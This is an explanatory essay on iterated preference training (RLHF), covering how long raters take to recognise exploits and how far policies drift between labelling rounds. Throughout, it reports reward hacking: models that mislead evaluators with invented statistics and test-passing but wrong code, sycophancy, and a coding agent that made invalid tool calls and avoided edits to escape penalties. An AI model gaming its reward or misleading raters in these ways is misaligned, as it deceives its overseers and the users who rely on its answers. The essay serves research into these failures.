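# The lag between rater adaptation and policy drift in iterated preference training

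## How iterated preference training works and where the delays arise

Preference training uses human judgements to improve a language model. People compare responses the model has written, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

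Developers often repeat preference training several times on the same model, and raters' judgments can change along the way. A rater who has seen the same flattering opening fifty times may stop rewarding it. This change affects the model only after several steps, and the model keeps changing in the meantime.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the language model, called the policy, writes two responses to the same prompt. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, picks the better one, and this judgement is called a comparison. Engineers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. Engineers use a reward model because having people judge every response would be too expensive.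 Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did and used the reward model to score the rest.

The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into a ranking. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it as

P(y₀ ≻ y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

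where x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the two responses, R(x, y) is the score of response y to that prompt, exp is the exponential function, and ≻ means "preferred to". The left side is the probability that a rater picks y₀. Equal scores give one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting R until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. There is one R for all the raters together.

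In the last step the policy maximises the score minus a penalty:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here R′ is the reward the policy receives, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes y in reply to x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, usually one already trained on example answers. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the reward for that response falls by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved, so the term is called the KL penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep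 its responses close to those on which the reward model was fitted. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it is the same for a real improvement as for a superficial trick that changes them equally.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so a policy that optimises it hard enough will find responses that the model scores wrongly. The score then keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, levels off and falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and tracked the gold score while policies optimised the smaller models. Under reinforcement learning, the gold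 score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, then falls because of the second term. A stronger KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on this curve but did not raise the curve, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to judge summaries from policies at different stages of optimisation. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the raters' choices. Some newer methods drop the reward model and update the policy directly from comparisons, but they show the pattern too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to them.

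Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on this gain and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. Beyond K ≈ log M, further divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful range by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

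### Offline, iterated and online training

Reward models fail mostly on responses unlike those they were fitted to, so the natural remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Training schemes differ in how often this is done.

In offline training, raters compare responses once, before optimisation starts, and the reward model then stays fixed. In iterated training, they work in rounds. Wolf and colleagues describe a procedure in which, in round k, the policy from round k − 1 generates responses, raters label them, engineers refit the reward model, and a new policy is optimised against it. In online training, raters label continuously while the policy is changing. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) formalises this by defining the data set after step t as the data set after step t − 1 plus the newest comparison, so old comparisons are never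 removed.

Ziegler and colleagues tried the online scheme with real raters. They fitted the reward model before optimisation began and refitted it 19 times during a run of two million generated responses. The fresh labels seem to have helped with summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred the online policy to an offline one trained with the same number of labels in 64% of cases according to the paper's results, or 71% according to its introduction. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, online labelling made no difference. The online scheme was also hard to run. The labelling company had at least a thousand questions waiting at any time, and the researchers often noticed drops in label quality only after a training run had ended. They concluded that labelling in batches was the better compromise.

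The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Ziegler and colleagues call collecting labels in rounds "batched", Stiennon and colleagues call it "offline", and Gao and colleagues describe it as an "online setup". "Online" also has a second sense, unrelated to raters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the word for how often the copy of the model that generates responses receives the latest weights, with "semi-online" for anything between the extremes. A rater's influence depends instead on the schedule of the labels, since a policy can be fully online in this second sense, with every response seconds old, while the reward model scoring those responses was trained on comparisons from months ago.

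### Two kinds of exploit

An exploit is a feature that raises a response's score without improving the response. There are two kinds, and new labels affect them very differently.

A reward-model exploit scores well with the reward model, but raters would reject it if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues produced one in the video game Pong by collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them, so the agent sometimes settled into endless volleys that repeated the same moves. For language models, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found strings of meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

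A rater exploit wins approval from the raters themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved. Flattery is a similar exploit in chat models. OpenAI suspects that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o sycophantic.

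The first kind can go away without any change in the raters. In the Pong experiment, the "rater" was a program that read the true game score, so its standards never changed, and spreading labels over the whole of training was enough to avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate the benefit for a policy that covers the distance d in k rounds of equal length, with fresh labels from the same gold model before each round. Each round covers only d/k, and if a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is d(a − b log d + b log k), which is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. They note that this formula must fail for large k.

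Wolf and colleagues have since run such rounds, again with a fixed gold model in place of people. They restarted the policy from the same supervised model each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

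None of this helps with the robot hand, because new labels from the same deceived evaluators would have rewarded the trick again, with more data behind it. The evaluators' judgement had to change, and OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that they could judge depth. Rater adaptation is a change in judgement that comes from exposure to the exploit itself. The simulations cannot show it, because a gold model is not changed by the responses it labels. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their study.

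Many real exploits combine the raters' own preferences with reward model error. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Human evaluators preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. The larger reward model preferred it 83% and 63% of the time. Some of the preference for length may therefore have come from the raters, but the reward model exaggerated it. Fresh labels could remove the exaggeration but would not change the raters' own preference for length.

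### Five delays between a rater and the policy

Suppose the policy has found a rater exploit and one rater can learn to recognize it. Five things must happen, in this order, before the rater's learning affects the policy.

1. Exposure. The exploit has to turn up in responses that this rater sees. Raters see very little of what a policy produces: in the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues, the largest runs used 60,000 human labels against two million generated responses. In iterated training, an exploit that emerges halfway through optimisation also has to wait for the next batch. Labelling current outputs reveals errors that a fixed set of comparisons hides, but, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, it remains limited to what the policy actually writes.

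2. Recognition. The rater has to notice that the feature is a trick. With gibberish this takes a second. With the robot hand it took a change to the picture, and for some exploits it may never happen.

3. Changed comparisons. The new judgement has to reverse a choice. A comparison records only which response won, so a rater who now dislikes the exploit leaves a trace only on pairs where that dislike tips the balance. The labels then have to get back to the developer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes vendors delivering them in weekly batches.

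4. A refitted reward model. Until engineers refit it, the reward model goes on paying for the exploit. When they do, the new comparisons usually join the old ones, since both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues retrained on everything collected so far. In the standard format a comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, with no field for who made it or when. A rater who has learned something therefore looks much like a rater who disagrees with the others, and disagreement is common: Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

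5. An updated policy. The policy has to train against the new scores for long enough to change its habits. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, one such optimisation took about 320 GPU-days of computing. Where developers continue from the previous policy instead of restarting, bad habits can also persist, and Wolf and colleagues found that badly overoptimised policies were hard to recover.

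The lag is the time from an exploit's first appearance to the first policy update that penalises it. In iterated training, the minimum is about one round. An exploit that emerges during policy optimisation in round 3 first reaches raters in the batch for round 4. If they recognise it immediately, the round 4 reward model can penalise it, and the lag is about one round. If they need that whole batch to learn to recognise it, their comparisons don't change until round 5, and the lag is at least two rounds. In offline training the lag never ends, because raters make no further comparisons. Online training shortens the wait for labels and for refitting, but it doesn't help raters recognise exploits any faster.

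All of this assumes that people supply the labels. Developers now also use comparisons made by AI models, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest systems is unknown. Even when people supply the labels, a change in one rater's judgement may not affect the policy. That rater's comparisons may be too few to change a reward model fitted to everybody's. They may also arrive too late because of policy drift, the steady change in what the policy writes during optimisation. By the time the penalty for one trick takes effect, the policy may be using another.

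## How far the policy moves between batches of human labels

Whether a penalty arrives in time depends on how often new human judgements enter the reward and how much the policy changes in between. In published schedules, the time between updates ranges from two hours to several weeks, while a policy can learn a new habit in about a day.

### Where human comparisons still drive training

Much of the reinforcement learning in 2026 involves no raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as the current standard. These come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests on code, and they allow much longer optimisation than a reward model fitted to preferences. For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written criteria that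 a second language model applies to judge each response.

A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues therefore still see value in preference models for open-ended tasks, because these models can capture qualities that are hard to write down. They test on creative writing and clinical counselling, and for counselling they use a reward model trained on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations.

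*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta uses human comparisons in a large product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also built models that predict what users will do, such as react with a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but gave them a supporting role because user behaviour remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta tried five user signals and ended up relying on two, which it used to select training examples. Nie, Guan and colleagues still consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

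Human comparisons matter most in conversation, counselling and creative work. These are also the areas where it is hardest to catch a policy exploiting its raters' weaknesses, because unit tests can't detect flattery.

### Published schedules

The best-known early schedule comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. Anthropic added the 22,000 comparisons that crowdworkers made in this phase to its older data. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, so Anthropic gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

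The fresh comparisons seem to have been more useful than the same number of old ones. Bai and colleagues trained two policies on data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other was split equally among comparisons of that kind, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons from the weekly phase. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the pool of crowdworkers had changed during the project, and the researchers thought it had probably improved, so some of the advantage may have come from better raters rather than fresher responses.

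Meta collected far more labels for Llama 2 in 2023, but it did not update the policy after every batch. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Over the same project, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, or about one for every three batches. So a rater who changed their mind just after one version's data closed could have waited around three weeks for the next version to start training. Llama 3 later went through six rounds, each with new preference annotations.

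Touvron and colleagues gathered comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning. To check for overoptimisation, they also scored responses with a second reward model trained on a range of public data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. This check would miss an exploit that the raters behind both reward models liked.

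The more recent character models followed a slower schedule. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025, roughly one every five weeks. Each deployment included a seven-day test on randomly chosen users, and seven of the eight new models increased engagement. Nie and colleagues also changed the questions they gave annotators when they noticed new failures. One standing question asked whether a response was "templated", meaning that it repeated a phrase or pattern found across many responses. Such an instruction can change every annotator's judgement at once, even if some haven't noticed the pattern themselves.

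### Training on user behaviour

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its models far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

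0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs responses from the current version of the model, which means that Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

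In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, compared with about five weeks for Meta's character models. Cursor reports that edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

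In this arrangement, a user who has learned to distrust some kind of suggestion can affect training the same day by rejecting it, so most of the delays after recognition nearly disappear. But Cursor also describes two exploits that the fast loop did not correct.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened.

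Engineers fixed both problems by changing the reward. They started counting broken tool calls as negative examples, and they adjusted the editing reward after monitoring revealed the decline. Neither fix required users to change their judgement. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken calls from the start, but the pipeline discarded the evidence, and running the pipeline more often would not have recovered it. The lag depended on how long engineers took to notice each problem and repair the reward.

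Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, and that each attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for the two exploits they found, because monitoring detects a sharp drop in editing. But an exploit that users like would raise acceptance and reduce complaints, so the same monitoring would record it as an improvement.

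Even this loop may slow down. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit because most interactions are short. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less often, though each piece would concern a finished result.

### Inside a single round

When a reward model scores the policy's responses in place of human raters, most of the policy's movement happens while no new human judgements are coming in. In the last stage of training Llama 2, Meta used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in runs of 200 to 400 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote 512 responses, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made eight small updates to the policy. A full run made 1,600 to 3,200 updates using roughly 100,000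 to 200,000 responses, all scored by fixed reward models. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the largest model, a run took 18 to 37 hours, so the policy could finish moving for that round well before the next weekly batch of labels arrived.

Bai and colleagues tested how far a policy can safely move on one set of labels by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores were fairly close for the first 150,000 or so training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training model.

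That figure is of the same order as the length of a Llama 2 run, although the models and data differ too much for a close comparison. It is also an optimistic limit, because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves. A trick that fooled them would have scored well with both reward models and caused no disagreement. A habit can also spread within a shorter run. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% over 200 training steps, or about 100,000 responses.

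### Why a reward model goes out of date

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that overoptimisation can occur even when the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, if they all concern responses from the starting model.

Their argument depends on the fact that a reward model can only approximate human preferences. Fitting it to the starting model's responses gives the best approximation for those responses, but as the policy changes, the best approximation for its new responses generally has different parameters. Suppose a simple reward model can only learn whether longer is better. If the starting model writes answers that are too short, raters usually choose the longer one, and the reward model correctly learns to favour length. Once the policy writes answers that are too long, the same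 rule is wrong, and collecting more comparisons of short answers would not correct it.

The estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow. The direction in which training pushes the policy is then generally inconsistent too. The only exception is the first update, when the policy is still the same as the starting model.

Since new comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

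w = [πᵢ(y₊ | x) · πᵢ(y₋ | x)] / [π₀(y₊ | x) · π₀(y₋ | x)]

where y₊ is the response the rater chose, y₋ is the one the rater rejected, πᵢ is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model. If each response has become ten times as likely, the pair counts a hundred times as much. They then refit the reward model with these weights, continue training the policy, and repeat.

The full formula also contains the probability that a rater prefers y₊ to y₋, once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The two cancel because the method assumes that human preferences are constant. It therefore corrects for policy drift but not for rater adaptation. If raters once chose the flattering answer and would now reject it, the method could give their old choice more weight because the policy has since become more flattering. The method also requires relevant pairs, and the old comparisons may not include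 an exploit that was extremely rare in the starting model's responses.

The experiments used a gold reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, summaries from ordinary PPO scored higher than the reference summary 62.9% of the time. The corrected method raised this win rate to 71.4% with one refit of the reward model and 73.6% with two. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three or four percentage points.

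The researchers also measured the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy move further overall. Much of the improvement came from this change. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, plain PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method with two refits scored 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without refitting the reward model.

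The weights were also very mild in practice. Probabilities of whole responses can differ by enormous factors, which makes the raw weights unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. The theory explains well why old comparisons mislead, but the experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting can replace new comparisons.

Another approach trains the reward model on its own scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, have the current policy write several responses to each prompt and compare each response's score with the score expected for that prompt. They remove the unclear cases, then train the reward model to score above-average responses higher and below-average responses lower. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, with no new human labels. The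 method keeps the reward model trained on current responses, but because it relies on the existing scores, it further raises the score of any exploit that already scores above average.

### What shorter rounds achieve

If old labels mislead the policy, shorter rounds should help. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each prompt. The choices arrived in batches of 64, and the schedules differed in when they used those choices.

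- Offline training served as the baseline.
- Periodic training, their name for iterated training, had rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Over 200,000 choices this gives about eight rounds.
- Online training adjusted both models slightly after every batch of 64, which gives over 3,000 updates.
- Information-directed training did the same, but it also selected the pairs from which it expected to learn most. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm picked the two on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most.

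All three alternatives did much better than offline training for the same number of choices. The information-directed version did best by a wide margin. It matched the offline result for 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, before the periodic scheme would have made its first update. By extending the curves, the researchers predict that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, but this is far beyond the range they tested.

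Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The later method trains the policy on the predicted chance that a response beats its rival, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. The tenfold gain therefore comes from frequent updates, the constant and the selection of pairs together, and does not measure the value of a faster schedule alone.

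These choices came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model was used to evaluate the finished policies, so any exploit that raised its scores during training would also have raised the final result. It responded immediately and, like other gold models, applied a fixed standard. The experiment shows that a learner can make good use of rapid feedback from a constant judge, but not what happens when the judge is slow or changing.

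If people made the choices, most of the training time would be spent waiting for their labels. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make about 310 updates. These would take 13 days if raters worked around the clock and returned each batch within an hour, or six years at one batch a week. A developer could ask many raters for larger batches, but the policy would then move further on each batch, as it does in periodic training.

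Choosing the most informative pairs also affects which exploits raters see. A pair has little expected information when the reward model is already confident about the winner. If the model confidently scores flattering responses above plain ones, raters will seldom be asked to compare the two, and a rater who has come to dislike flattery will have few chances to say so.

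## Whether raters learn to see through an exploit, and how fast

More frequent labelling and refitting do not shorten the time a rater needs to recognise an exploit. Direct measurements are scarce, but experiments on misleading answers and machine-written text give a rough idea. People can improve within about twenty examples if someone tells them the right answer after each one. Without such feedback, they may improve slowly, not improve at all, or become suspicious of the wrong things.

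### What raters are up against

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after preference training. The two models had seven billion parameters each, tiny by 2026 standards, but the experiment remains useful because it checked people's judgements against known correct answers.

In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) was right. They also saw the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers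 had started with 45 and 20 candidates, given each ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were better than average.

Preference training made evaluators much more likely to accept wrong outputs as right. This false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in question answering and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. It rose similarly, from 46.7% to 70.2%, for a second question-answering model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. The models hardly improved at either task.

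The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively. Its arguments for wrong answers were also consistent, whereas the earlier version's sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

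This last exploit came from the evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. The model learned to pass quick checks, and evaluators who relied on them approved its work. The false positive rate rose much less when the researchers rewarded full correctness instead.

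Evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Errors increased for 90% of the programmers and more than 70% of the question-answering evaluators, so a few gullible people were not responsible for the result.

The study does not show whether the evaluators were starting to see through the exploit. Each person saw a question only once, because a second look might have helped, and nobody knew which model had written which response. Wen and colleagues report error rates for each model, but not separately for early and late judgements. A follow-up on the same problem, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric,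 weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This paper also compares a model before and after training, so it does not show whether the evaluators would have learned to resist.

### What people learn from practice

Better evidence on learning comes from a related task, telling machine-written text from human writing. The skill is similar because the reader has to notice a recurring pattern in text that looks fine at first glance, though machine style is not itself an exploit.

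Some people become very good at detecting machine-written text without any formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 English articles, half of them written by models. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing and editing was wrong on only one article. In the first batch of 60, these five flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles on average and 3% to 4% of the human ones. Four readers who rarely used such models, or used them only for other things, flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones. These four were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.03 on a five-point scale against 4.39.

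The five experts are a small and unusual sample. Russell and colleagues found the first one among five initial recruits, then looked for four more people with a similar background. The experts probably learned something from heavy use, but people who edit text for a living may also have been more perceptive readers to begin with. The study does not show how long the learning took.

The skill raters learn can be narrow. One expert caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's articles even after they were paraphrased, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, and none of those o1-Pro wrote when prompted to sound more human. This expert had treated informal language as a sign of a human author. Another relied heavily on words that GPT-4o overused. On articles by Anthropic's Claude, that expert's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and false alarms rose from zero to 30%. The other three remained accurate,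 and the majority vote of the five still caught 29 of 30 articles by o1-Pro and all 30 of the humanised ones. In iterated training the policy changes every round, so a rater who has learned a single cue could lose the skill in the same way.

In an experiment at Charles University in Prague, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Everyone judged 17 scored pairs. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the right answer after each pair, and the others saw their results only at the end. The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group.

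With feedback, each further trial multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 1.054. Over sixteen further trials, this compounds to a factor of 2.3, enough to raise someone's accuracy from 55% to 74%, though the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. Without feedback, accuracy did not change significantly from trial to trial.

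The participants without feedback seem to have kept following bad rules. Many assumed that the passage they found easier to read was the one written by a human. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when this was true as when it was false, compared with about three times in the feedback group. They also made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and were right less than half the time at the highest confidence level.

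Prior use of AI made no difference in either group, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI in any way, while the experts in Russell and colleagues' study used it specifically for writing. Russell and colleagues classed people who used language models only for other tasks as non-experts, and those people did badly. People may learn little from seeing a lot of machine text unless they pay attention to the prose. Milička and colleagues also used passages of about 100 words, which contain fewer clues than the whole articles Russell and colleagues used.

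Seeing labelled examples before starting work can help raters detect machine text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 annotators with expertise in language models identified human and machine text in nine languages with an average accuracy of 87.6%. Those who first saw a few labelled examples were more confident and more accurate, but the comparison is loose because the groups often judged different kinds of text. The ability to detect machine text also does not imply a preference for human text. Annotators were about evenly split between the two overall, and tended to prefer the machine text when they could not tell which was which.

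Labelling persuasion is probably the task closest to recognising a rater exploit. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied people who marked attempts at social influence in text. Over the project they agreed with one another more often, and models trained on their labels performed better, which suggests that their competence grew. The gain was clearest among expert annotators. But the task had no objective answers, and people can come to agree by adopting the same mistaken rule.

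### Why feedback matters

Paid raters rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in the Czech experiment. A comparison between two chat responses usually has no answer key, so a rater who approves an invented statistic may never learn that it was false.

Raters are also poor at catching their own mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. One participant rejected a response that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it for its accurate information after the swap. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

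The page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so part of this may be ordinary forgetting. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they still had some memory of it. Even so, people who can't say which response they just picked are unlikely to connect that choice with a problem discovered a week later.

Users have an advantage here because some act on the advice and find out whether it was good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's response right after the conversation and again when a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8, relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18, and clarity fell in 29 and never rose.

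This is weak statistical evidence. Only one of the five measures tested on eight people, the change in trust, was significant (p = 0.045). If the first ratings were high, they also had more room to fall than to rise.

In the interviews, one participant described confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy because ChatGPT had described it, then learning from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, outside the rated conversations, and needed YouTube to understand it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues distinguish between revising a rating after seeing the outcome and revising it after checking another source. Either kind of revision can happen within days, long before the next round of training in many projects.

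Most of these revisions were about a single answer each. To resist an exploit, a person has to generalise from single answers to a type of response. One participant did this, noticing that the chatbot tended to be overly affirming and deciding to take its praise less seriously. The participant credited the study's repeated questions, which suggests that prompts to reflect mattered as well as experience.

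*RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate a conversation only after seeing its simulated outcome. A user asks for advice and makes a decision, such as buying a product, and a language model simulates what happens next, including whether the product meets the user's needs. This is meant to stop rewarding chatbots for raising false hopes, which can leave a user satisfied at the end of a chat but disappointed later. Human evaluators might also learn which kinds of reassurance tend to come before a bad result. The method depends on the simulation being realistic.

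A cheaper option would be to add comparison pairs with a known flaw and tell raters when they miss it. This gives the immediate feedback that worked in the Czech experiment. But a developer can only plant exploits it already knows about, and it could also address those by changing the instructions or the reward directly.

### Better detection or blanket suspicion

A rater who starts rejecting responses with a certain feature may have learned to recognise an exploit, or may have become suspicious of everything that looks like it. To tell which, we need to know how often the rater rejects bad responses and how often they reject good ones. Learning widens the gap between these rates, while suspicion raises both. In the first batch of articles that Russell and colleagues tested, the gap was about 89 percentage points for the experts and 5 for the non-experts. The non-experts were still suspicious,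 since they flagged about half of all the articles.

Such suspicion can form around a feature that raters once rewarded, such as the phrase "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that papers on language processing from 2026 use the phrase about seven times as often as papers from 2019. They suspect that preference training is partly responsible. In two data sets of human comparisons, responses containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning than responses of similar length without it. These responses may have been better in other ways, but the phrase could well be a mild rater exploit.

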